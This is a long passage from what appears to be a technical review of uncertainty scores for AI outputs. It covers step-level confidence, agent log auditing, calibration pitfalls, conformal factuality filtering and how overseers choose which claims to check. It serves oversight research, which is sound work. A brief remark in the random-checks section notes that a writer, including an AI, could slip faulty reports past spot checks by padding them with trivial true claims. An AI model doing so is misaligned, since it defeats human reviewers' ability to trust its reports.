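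Theron used Claude to study whether models detect their own mistakes as they make them. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After every step, they reported their confidence in that step and in everything so far being right. Theron then analysed 2,017 attempts that contained an error, on problems that the same model solved only some of the time.

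The models' confidence hardly changed when they went wrong. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that everything so far was right was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more in 9% of cases for Llama and in under 2% for the other three models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56 for both confidence in the step and confidence in the whole chain. The two confidences were almost identical, so the models weren't adding up the risk from earlier steps. At the first error, Qwen's stated confidence in the whole chain was nine points higher than the product of its step confidences.

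The models could respond to doubt when it came from outside. Theron replaced both figures after a wrong step with 10% and told the models to re-examine their work if the second one was below 50%. Llama then reached the right answer in 32.5% of attempts, compared with 16.6% when the figures were 95%. But low confidence after a correct step made Llama abandon good reasoning, and its success rate fell by 22.8 points. If p is the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, flagging helps on balance when

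15.9p > 22.8(1 − p)

so at least 59% of the flags must be right. For the other models this threshold ranged from 21% to 81%. An overseer who asks a model to reconsider a step should therefore have good reason to think the step is wrong.

These were small models without long training in reasoning, and stronger ones may monitor themselves better. Token probabilities also have problems in long chains. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the average gap between token confidence and final-answer accuracy rose from 0.19 at the first step to 0.31 at the eighth. The individual steps weren't labeled for correctness, so the result doesn't show that token confidence is a worse measure of whether later steps are correct.

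Averaging uncertainty over a whole chain of reasoning can hide the steps that matter. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used internal signals at a few important tokens to predict whether a chain was reliable, and got the best results with only five tokens. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) slightly changed the numbers that represent the text inside the model to look for wrong steps and fragile ones, which are correct but could easily have gone another way.

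### Steps in agents' action logs

An agent's log is harder to score than a mathematical solution because its steps include searches, clicks and commands, and one early mistake can affect hundreds of later actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors in different steps are correlated, because each action depends on the agent's earlier output. Multiplying the step scores as if they were independent would therefore misestimate the risk of an error in the whole run.

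*Last Step Matters* (2026) calculates uncertainty for each action and combines the values into one score for the run, such as the average or only the last value. Its main finding is that early uncertainty does not predict failure in long runs. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found that uncertainty does help identify runs that will fail. But no single signal reliably showed which step to intervene at, and four ways of intervening barely agreed on the best step. The scores seem more useful for choosing which log to read than where in it to start.

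Finding the cause of a failure is difficult even after the run has failed. *FALAT* (2026), which searches back through the dependencies between steps, identified the exact decisive error in 46% of automatically generated logs and 29% of hand-crafted ones. Claude Sonnet 4 without this method found it in 39% and 19%. FALAT's wrong answers were usually only a few steps from the error, so they would still save an overseer much of the reading.

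When a method narrowly misses the step where a mistake began, it often picks a step that passed the mistake on. *SIRCA* (2026) adds a final review to catch these errors. For instance, if its first choice is a scrolling action late in the log, the review may change that choice to an earlier search that led the agent to the wrong page.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Step scores apply to the reasoning that a model writes down, which may not be how it reached its answer. In 231 of Theron's 2,017 attempts with a wrong step, the final answer was still right. The model may have corrected the mistake later, or the mistake may not have affected the answer, but the model may also have used reasoning it never wrote down. The written text does have some influence, since changing only the stated confidence changed how often the models succeeded.

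If the written steps are a valid argument for the answer, the answer is right no matter how the model found it, so step scores can still help an overseer check a calculation or a proof. They are much less useful for finding out why a model did something. If an agent recommends a supplier and lists four true reasons, high scores for all four don't rule out a fifth reason that it left out. The actions in the agent's log are better evidence, if the software running the agent recorded them rather than the agent itself.

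A formal proof doesn't need step scores, because a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent programs had checked the proof, and two others confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. People didn't have to read the steps, only to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already done.

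Such a statement is easy to get wrong. The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a true statement weaker than the one intended. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that it did. Other statements are hard to check because they are long. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, and somebody would have to check them before relying on a proof.

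## Testing the scores and setting a cut-off

Few outputs come with a proof that a computer can check, so somebody has to find out by experiment how well a set of scores picks out false claims. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect outputs from the intended use, written by the same model and split by the same splitter.
2. Label each claim as true or false without looking at its score. People can do this, or an automatic judge whose labels people have checked on a sample.
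3. Divide the outputs into two parts, and use one to choose the scoring method and set the cut-off.
4. Measure the results on the other part.

Tuning and testing the cut-off on the same claims makes the results look too good, because the cut-off fits chance features of those claims.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure for AI summaries of medical documents. They randomly split each of five collections, which held between 123 and 500 documents, 100 times, using 70% for setting cut-offs and 30% for testing. GPT-5 labelled each summary sentence as supported by the source document or not, and two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a summary contained any unsupported sentence. Agreement on individual sentences was lower, even between the clinicians,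 so the sentence-level results are less certain.

### The measures

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The tester groups claims with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose a model gives 60 claims a confidence of 90%, and 48 (80%) are true. It gives the other 40 claims a confidence of 60%, and 26 (65%) are true. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

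The Brier score is the squared gap between confidence and truth, averaged over all claims. Some of the training methods use the same squared gap as a penalty. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. When errors are rare, both calibration error and the Brier score can look excellent even if the confidence scores are useless. If 97% of claims are true and a model gives every claim 97% confidence, its calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is only 0.03, but an overseer can't tell from the scores which claims to check. It therefore helps to compare a model's Brier score with the one this uniform answer would get.

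Two other measures describe what happens at a particular cut-off:

precision = false claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged

recall = false claims flagged ÷ all false claims

(This precision is different from the factual precision of a text.) Low precision means many wasted checks, and low recall means many confident errors.

The prediction-rejection ratio covers all cut-offs at once. The tester removes the most doubtful claims one by one and records the accuracy of the rest. Suppose two of ten claims are false. A perfect ranking removes both at once, so accuracy rises from 80% to 89% and then 100%, while random removal leaves it at 80% on average. The ratio is

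(average accuracy with these scores − average with random removal) ÷ (average with a perfect ranking − average with random removal)

so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A ranking that put one true claim between the two false ones would score about 0.93. Bakman and colleagues mainly use this ratio because it is less sensitive to how common errors are.

For an overseer with limited time, the most direct measure is recall at a fixed checking budget, which is the share of all false claims she would find by checking a given number of the most doubtful claims. One example is the earlier figure of 55% of errors found in 400 checks of SpanUQ's spans.

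### When errors are rare

Scores with a high AUROC can still have poor precision. Suppose 30 of 1,000 claims are false, the scores have an AUROC of 0.90, and the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows four possible cut-offs. The last column gives the precision that the same scores would have if 300 of the claims were false.

| True claims flagged | False claims flagged | Precision | Precision if 30% of claims were false |
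|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 970 | 12 of 30 | 39% | 90% |
| 49 of 970 | 17 of 30 | 26% | 83% |
| 97 of 970 | 21 of 30 | 18% | 75% |
| 194 of 970 | 25 of 30 | 11% | 64% |

AUROC is 0.90 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common false claims are. But with 970 true claims, wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. The scores are still useful, because an overseer with time for 50 checks would find about 15 of the 30 errors, compared with one or two if she picked claims at random.

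A real test gave results very close to those in the first row. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained small modules to find the token where a false span begins. In one test set, only 2.4% of tokens were the start of an error. Their simplest module had an AUROC of 0.90, but a precision of 32% and a recall of 39%. The test may be a little harsh, because it counts a flag that falls one word late as a mistake, even though that flag would still send a reader to the right place.

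For errors this sparse, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.33 for that module and would be 0.024 for guessing. Even this measure doesn't show how many false alarms to expect, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out about software that looks for rare early cancers. A test report should therefore include the counts of flags and missed errors at the cut-off that people will use.

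### What distorts a test

Mistakes in the labels can hide a good score. If a fraction p of the labels are wrong at random, according to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025),

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% wrong labels, a true AUROC of 0.90 would measure as 0.82. That figure assumes a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, and the drop is much larger when false claims are rare. If 30 of 1,000 claims are false and a judge gets 10% of the labels wrong, it marks 97 true claims and only 27 false ones as false. The measured AUROC then falls to about 0.59, and someone might discard a good scoring method because of the judge's errors.

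Labelling mistakes that follow the same pattern as a method's scores favour that method, while random mistakes favour none on average. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared eight scoring methods under seven ways of labelling short answers. Some labelling methods count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and these tend to mark long answers as wrong. Answer length did well as an uncertainty score under such labels, but came last when language models did the labelling.

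In a check of 450 answers, the language-model judges also agreed most closely with people. Santilli and colleagues recommend using these judges after comparing them with human labels for the task. They warn that if the same model both scores and judges the answers, its mistakes in the two roles may coincide and make the scores look better than they are.

Response length can make test results misleading even when the labels are right, because a long response has more places to go wrong. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of one model's responses that contained an error rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Word count therefore predicts errors quite well across all responses, but its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57 among responses of similar length. Comparing scores among responses of similar length shows whether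 they add any information about errors beyond word count.

Another common mistake is to treat claims from the same response as independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong, so 25 claims from one biography contain much less information than 25 claims from different ones. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent claims by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per response and r is the correlation between them. With 50 responses of 25 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,250 claims contain only as much information as about 216 independent ones. An error rate of 10% would then have a margin of about four points either way, instead of the 1.7 points calculated by assuming independence. For the same reason, all the claims from one response should go into the same part of the data, or the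 tuning set will contain near copies of claims in the test set.

Finally, a test set may be easier than real use. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six popular test sets and found that four put the correct answer and a false one together in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98. That score used no information about a model's knowledge, so a similar result from a more sophisticated method proves little.

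Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested 22 methods on RAGTruth, which consists of answers that models wrote freely from supplied documents. All 22 had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57. On another set of freely written answers, two modules trained on internal states reached about 0.91, but most other methods stayed near 0.5. These tests scored whole responses and mostly used methods that read a model's internals, so they don't overturn the better claim-level results for agreement between samples, but they do show that a good result on one test set is weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

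### Whether a cut-off survives a change of data

A scoring method may rank claims well on new data but need a different cut-off because its scores have all shifted up or down. AUROC can't detect this shift, since it depends only on the ranking.

Bakman and colleagues measured the problem for 19 scoring methods, using short answers from Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. For every target recall between 0 and 100%, they set a cut-off on 500 questions and applied it to 1,000 others. They averaged the gap between the target and the recall they got. In the main experiment, they tested on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with cut-offs set on other TriviaQA questions, real search queries or school mathematics. The table shows the average gap for Llama, in percentage points.

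| Method | Cut-off from trivia | From search queries | From mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Average token probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

With a gap of 25 points, an overseer who set a cut-off to catch 80% of errors might catch only 55%. The gap can also go the other way, so that she catches more errors than planned but wastes more checks. Fifteen of the 19 methods were off by more than ten points in at least one of the TriviaQA tests. Semantic entropy was one of the four exceptions. A second experiment, which tested the cut-offs on school mathematics, gave similar results.

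Calibration can also fail when the data changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method for adjusting token probabilities that gave well-calibrated confidence on familiar data. When the method was moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, it did worse than the unadjusted probabilities.

The remedy is to label some examples from the new use. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions, with a method that accepts an answer only if it can guarantee a low error rate. For two of the models, a cut-off from a different dataset was so strict that the method accepted nothing. It also accepted nothing with fewer than 50 labelled examples from the new dataset, but accepted 28% of the answers with 50 examples and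 70% with 500.

### Conformal factuality

Instead of aiming for a certain recall, an overseer may want a cut-off that makes most responses free of unflagged errors. Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns almost any score into a guarantee, offers a way to find one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to claims and deleted those that fell below the cut-off:

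1. GPT-4 answers a set of prompts and splits each answer into claims. People label the claims, and a scoring method gives each one a confidence.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true. This lies just above the score of the most confident false claim.
3. Sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With n answers, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of answers that may still contain an error.
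4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off and have GPT-4 join up the rest.

Suppose an answer has three true claims, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two false ones, scored 0.6 and 0.3. The safe cut-off for this answer is just above 0.6, which removes both false claims but also the true one scored 0.5.

Suppose there are 50 labelled answers and α is 10%. Since 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, the method takes the 46th cut-off. If a new answer comes from the same source as the others, its own safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 46th is 46 ÷ 51, or 90.2%, and whenever that happens, every claim the method keeps is true. Taking 90% of 50 would give the 45th cut-off and a chance of only 88.2%, which is why the method uses n + 1 instead of n. With 50 answers, the guarantee can't exceed 50 ÷ 51,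 or about 98%. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 answers.

The guarantee covers whole answers, which is much stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be right. It would hold even with random scores, but the cut-off would then have to remove nearly every claim.

The 90% guarantee holds only on average, over new prompts and over possible sets of labelled answers, so any particular set may give a cut-off that does worse. The new answers must also resemble the labelled ones, so a change of model or topic can break the guarantee. "True" means only that the labeller would have accepted the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their 150 answers themselves because they had found many errors in paid annotators' work, and they accepted subjective claims along with factual ones.

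Random labelling mistakes usually make such a method stricter, because a confident true claim wrongly labelled false pushes the cut-off up. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped up to 15% of the labels for their image descriptions, the share their method withheld rose from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026), which applies a similar method to AI judges that compare pairs of answers, found that with 20% of labels flipped, many judges could give almost no verdicts. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because if a judge accepts a common misconception every time, the cut-off will be too low and the guarantee will still appear to hold.

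Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by how many of five further answers contained it. Before filtering, only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies had no false claims. Raising this to about 80% meant deleting around half of all claims. Filtering removed the date and place of birth and the award nominations from one biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept most of his career. A gain of 15 percentage points required deleting about a quarter of the claims for everyday search questions and about a tenth for mathematics problems.

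### Uneven guarantees and lost claims

An average of 90% can include large differences between topics. If common topics make up four-fifths of the prompts and 98% of the filtered answers on them are free of errors, the overall figure is 90% even if only 58% of the filtered answers on rare topics are error-free. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested biographies of 8,516 people and found that, with a single cut-off, the error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

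This method varies the cut-off with features of the prompt, so that the guaranteed rate holds within each group the user specifies in advance. It kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. It can't guarantee the rate for every individual prompt, which would require strong assumptions about the data.

Cherian and colleagues also tried to keep more of the text by lowering the guaranteed probability that it contains no errors. When GPT-3.5 was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing almost all of its short answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. For medical questions in general, their method chose a guarantee for each answer, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. The guarantees ranged from 50 to 85% and were close to the actual rates of error-free answers. An overseer might find a nearly complete answer labelled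 "63% likely to contain no errors" more useful than two surviving sentences, though the label doesn't show her where any errors are.

Better scores keep more claims without weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible. This raised the share kept under a 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%, though most claims were still lost. GPT-3.5 labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers that were mostly AI-written.

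Filtering reasoning requires a different rule, because deleting one step can make the next one meaningless. If a filter removed only the faulty addition from the pencil calculation, the next step would start from 194 with nothing to show where that number came from. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) therefore require every step they keep to follow from the question, accepted facts and the steps kept before it.

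GPT-4o first maps which steps depend on which. At each possible cut-off, the method then removes the steps that score below it and everything that depends on them. It finds the safe cut-off for each labelled solution, sorts these cut-offs and takes the one at the corrected position, as before. The method can also raise or lower its confidence in a step based on the steps that build on it. On competition mathematics, it kept close to 80% of the claims while 90% of the filtered solutions were sound. Filtering each claim separately missed the target when the researchers judged solutions by this stricter standard.

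At the 90% level, only 64% of the solutions without errors still contained the right final answer. But the remaining steps were a good starting point for another attempt. When GPT filled in the gaps in a filtered solution, its error rate fell from 28% to 11%, compared with 17% when the filter had treated claims separately. GPT-4o had trouble mapping longer solutions, so the method may not yet suit long proofs.

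In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual success measure is misleading because it counts an empty answer as free of errors. If a filter empties 40% of the answers and one in six of the rest contains a false claim, the filter scores 90% for factuality, but only 83% of the answers that still contain text are free of errors. They propose reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, how many of those are free of errors, and how often the filtered text still contains enough to answer the question.

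They also tested what happens when the guarantee's assumptions fail. Factuality fell below the target when they used labelled claims from GPT-4 to set the cut-off for answers by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The shortfall was largest in mathematics. Factuality also fell below the target when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. When they put the same proportion of false claims into the labelled set, factuality met the target again, but far more answers were empty. In practice nobody knows that proportion in advance, so a cut-off needs fresh labels whenever the model or its sources change.

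More encouragingly, they found that when the scoring method had access to a reference document, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Deleting or flagging

Deletion makes sense when nobody will check the output. An overseer who can check is better off seeing the doubtful claims, as she is with the claims that CURE drops, so the same cut-off can be used to flag claims instead of deleting them. For the GPT-4 biographies, she would have to check around half of the claims to reach the 80% level, but she could keep all the true ones.

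*CARE*, the system for medical summaries, works this way. Bedi and colleagues aimed to have unflagged errors in at most 15% of summaries, and in tests the average was between 6% and 13%, depending on the type of document. The system flagged 8 to 24% of the sentences, including 83 to 95% of the unsupported ones. On the documents that clinicians had labelled, it flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported. From these figures and the error rates, we can estimate that between about a fifth and a half of the flagged sentences were really unsupported. Deleting the flagged sentences would therefore have removed mostly supported sentences, whereas flagging them means that a reader has to check each one against the source document.

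*CARE* also marks source sentences that seem important but have no counterpart in the summary. A filter that only deletes can't find these omissions. *CARE* marked 26% of the source sentences in short radiology reports, but 62 to 72% in the three collections with the longest documents, which hardly narrows the search.

Flagging a claim instead of deleting it weakens the guarantee in one respect. A flagged error stays in the text until somebody corrects it, so the guarantee covers only the unflagged part. An overseer who runs out of time can keep the flagged claims she has confirmed and delete the ones she hasn't reached. If her checks are right, the finished text has the same guarantee as one with every flagged claim deleted, and it keeps more true claims.

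## Choosing which claims to check

A cut-off may flag more claims than an overseer has time to check, and some errors will remain among the unflagged ones. She therefore has to choose which claims to check. The simplest policy is to pick them at random. This needs no scores, so it serves as a baseline for measuring how much a scoring method adds.

### Random checks

Suppose an answer has 40 claims, four of them false, and the overseer can check eight. One claim in ten is false, so eight random checks catch 0.8 errors on average. At the first check, 36 of the 40 claims are true. If she picks a true one, 35 of the remaining 39 are true, and so on. The chance of missing every error is therefore

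(36 ÷ 40) × (35 ÷ 39) × … × (29 ÷ 33) ≈ 39%

For n claims, f of them false, and b checks, the chance of finding nothing wrong is

q = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what the overseer can conclude when every claim she checked was right. Their measure, the predictive value of a pass, is the probability that the whole text is free of errors after such a result. If a share p of texts have no errors and each of the others has f, it equals

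p ÷ [p + (1 − p)q]

If half of all texts are free of errors, eight clean checks in the example raise the probability that the text is error-free from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.39) ≈ 72%.

If a checker samples a fixed number of claims and passes a text when none is wrong, a pass becomes weaker evidence as texts get longer. Bańka and Chudziak built texts from claims already labelled in fact-checking datasets and checked five random claims in each. A ten-claim text with two errors passed 22% of the time, and a text that passed had a 0.82 probability of being error-free. With 80 claims and two errors, a faulty text passed 88% of the time, and that probability fell to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 they had assumed before checking. A human or AI writer could therefore get more faulty reports past the same number of checks by padding them with true but trivial claims.

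How high the predictive value should be depends on the stakes. If publishing a faulty text does four times as much harm as publishing a sound one does good, Bańka and Chudziak's rule is to accept a text only when the value is at least 80%. If each faulty text contains two errors, reaching 80% takes five checks for a text with ten claims and 40 for a text with 80. Reaching 90% takes seven checks and 53 checks, respectively. Long texts that are almost entirely right are therefore the hardest to clear. Length lowers the value less when the number of errors grows with the text. With one claim in five false, the value fell only from 82% to 76% between ten claims and 80.

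These experiments relied on a perfect checker and unrelated errors, so they confirm the formula but don't test it on real reports. The assumption that half of all texts are free of errors is also optimistic for long AI outputs. If only one in twenty is error-free, eight clean checks in the 40-claim example leave just a 12% probability that the text has no errors, so a handful of random checks can't certify a long report of that kind.

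### Checking flagged claims first

Suppose a scoring method flags ten of the 40 claims, and these contain three of the four errors. If the overseer uses her eight checks on flagged claims, she catches 8 × 3 ÷ 10 = 2.4 errors on average, three times as many as with random checks.

The text she leaves unchecked also becomes more reliable. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relation:

error rate among unchecked claims = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors found) ÷ (1 − share of claims checked)

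When 10% of claims are wrong, checking the flagged 20% of claims finds 60% of the errors and leaves an error rate of 5% among the unchecked claims (0.10 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8). Checking a random 20% corrects 20% of the errors on average, so the error rate among the unchecked claims stays at 10% (0.10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8).

Even simple confidence scores can be better than random choice for deciding what to check. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had four models sort tweets from disasters, for example by whether they were useful for humanitarian aid. Each model then stated how likely each of its labels was to be right. In all but one test, correcting the 20% of labels with the lowest confidence improved overall accuracy more than correcting a random 20%. The researchers assumed that the human reviewer never makes a mistake.

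dela Cruz and colleagues also tried showing a model a whole list of labelled tweets and asking it to pick the ones most in need of review. This worked less well. The models often returned the wrong number of items, and their choices changed when the researchers shuffled the list. An overseer who wants a model's help in choosing claims should therefore ask for a score for each claim and do the sorting herself.

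### Spot checks of unflagged claims

If the overseer checks only flagged claims, she learns nothing about the other 30, one of which is a confident error. If she moves two of her eight checks to randomly chosen unflagged claims, she catches on average 6 × 3 ÷ 10 = 1.8 errors among the flagged claims and 2 × 1 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.07 among the others. Her total falls from 2.4 errors per answer to about 1.9, and she finds the confident error in only one answer out of 15.

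Spot checks become useful when she adds up the results over many answers. After 50 similar answers, she will have made 100 spot checks and found about three confident errors. That suggests an error rate of 3% among unflagged claims, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 8%. Without spot checks, she could not tell whether her scoring method misses a quarter of the errors or most of them. But she will also have caught about 27 fewer errors than if she had used those 100 checks on flagged claims. It therefore makes sense to do most of the spot checks when the model, the subject or the scoring method is new, and to cut back once the results are steady. If she has time left after checking every flagged claim, she can do spot checks without missing any flagged errors.

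Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), if n independent random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. After 100 clean checks, that limit is 3%. Bringing it down to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean checks, and more if the claims come from the same few documents, because their errors tend to go together.

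A sample shows what a checking method misses only if it is chosen without using that method's verdicts. *PaperAnchor* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research papers, drew 300 numbers at random from the 1,192 that the agents had added or changed in 40 drafts. The researchers drew this sample before looking up any checker's verdict. Two AI audits agreed that 13 of the numbers, about 4%, were wrong, and disagreed about nine more. A human checker then recalculated 122 of the 300. Of the 13 errors that this person found, a program that recomputed each number from the data had caught 11, while an AI auditor had caught two. Checking only the numbers the auditor flagged would have missed the other 11.

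Some unflagged claims are much better candidates for a spot check than others. In Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European guidelines on heart disease, and a smaller model compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 judge 300 of the claims that the smaller model had accepted, and it disputed 11. A doctor who saw neither model's verdict reviewed all 11 and another 89 chosen at random from the other 289.

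| Accepted claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Share wrong | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second model | 11 | 3 | 27.3% | 10–57% |
| Random sample of the rest | 89 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.6–8% |

A check of a disputed claim was about twelve times as likely to find an error as a check of an undisputed one. The errors were small but could matter to a patient. For example, one claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The doctor reviewed every disputed claim but less than a third of the others, so the overall error rate isn't 5 in 100. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues put the error rate among accepted claims at 3.2%, with a range of 0.7 to 6.7%.

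The same figures imply that the 300 accepted claims contained nine or ten errors, only three of them in disputed claims. The disputed claims were therefore the best place to start, but an overseer who checked only those would probably miss about two-thirds of the errors, which were in claims that both models had accepted. These estimates are based on only five errors and one doctor's judgments. The second judge was also the model that wrote the answers, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes.

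Reviewing unflagged cases also reduces the harm from a weak detector. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments under the main US food-assistance programme. In the simulation, when staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met their error target if the AI flagged every detectable error, but only 17 did if it flagged 60% of them. When staff also gave unflagged cases ordinary review, the number fell only from 27 to 25.

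### When claim-level scores are worth having

A score for each whole answer takes less work to produce than a score for each claim, and sometimes it's enough. Suppose an overseer has ten answers of ten claims each. Twenty of the 100 claims are false, and she has time to check 20. The table shows how many errors she would catch on average if she checked claims at random, if she had an exact count of the errors in each answer, and if she had a perfectly accurate score for each claim.

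| How the 20 errors are spread | Random checks | Perfect answer scores | Perfect claim scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers with ten errors each | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Four answers with five errors each | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Ten answers with two errors each | 4 | 4 | 20 |

If two of the ten answers are wholly wrong, a checker can find them from the answer scores alone, and claim scores add nothing. If every answer has two errors, all ten get the same answer score, so using those scores is no better than choosing answers at random.

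Real claim scores are far from perfect. To beat perfect answer scores, the 20 claims they rate most doubtful must include more than ten errors with four bad answers, but only more than four if errors are spread evenly.

Studies of real outputs have found both patterns. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small test of chatbots answering questions about a set of documents, found that errors tended to cluster. Only 12 of the 40 answers contained errors, and those averaged four errors each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

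Errors were more scattered in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 answers in Arabic. Of the 1,789 answers with errors, only 22% had more than one marked error, and the median error was six words long. An answer score could still separate faulty answers from sound ones, but claim or span scores would help more because the overseer would otherwise have to search each faulty answer for a single bad phrase.

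When errors cluster, an overseer can use that pattern to find them without any scores. In the case with two wholly wrong answers, checking one claim from each of the ten answers would expose both bad ones. If she used her other ten checks on those two answers, she would find 12 errors in total. In practice she would probably reject both answers after two or three bad claims and save the remaining checks. This tactic fails when every answer has exactly two errors, because finding one makes the other claims in that answer less likely than average to be wrong.

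### How much a better score can add

Better uncertainty scores don't always help an overseer find more errors. The number of additional errors a new ranking can help her find is at most the smaller of the number of checks and the number of errors, minus the number of errors the current ranking already finds. When there are more errors than checks, this limit equals the number of checks that currently find no error. If every check already finds an error, better scores can't help her find more until she has time for more checks.

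*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts that link people, places and other entities. Language models extracted the facts from about 500 documents, and a classifier trained on labelled examples estimated which facts were wrong. The researchers then had another language model compare each fact with its source document, and retrained the classifier with the results. For the facts GPT-4.1 extracted, this raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.93. The table shows how many errors a reviewer would have found in those facts.

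| Share of facts checked | Checks | Errors found before | Errors found after | Errors found by a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 844 | 831 | 840 | 844 |
| 20% | 1,688 | 1,655 | 1,681 | 1,688 |
| 30% | 2,532 | 2,437 | 2,518 | 2,532 |

At the smallest budget, 98.5% of the old ranking's checks already found an error, so even a perfect ranking could have found only 13 more. The better scores found nine more, which was within the range of chance. At the 30% budget, they found 81 more. For facts extracted by another model, Qwen3.5-27B, the AUROC rose only from 0.87 to 0.89, and the only clear gain was at the 30% budget, with 48 more errors found out of a possible 167.

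These graphs had a much higher error rate than most AI-written text, with 69% of GPT-4.1's facts and 58% of Qwen's counted as wrong. When Lin and colleagues removed wrong facts at random until 80% of the remaining facts were right, the gain at the 10% budget rose from nine errors to 56 for GPT-4.1, and from about zero to 22 for Qwen. Better scores should therefore matter more for typical reports, where errors are rare and many checks find no error. In the earlier example, checking eight flagged claims catches 2.4 of the four errors, while a perfect ranking would catch all four.

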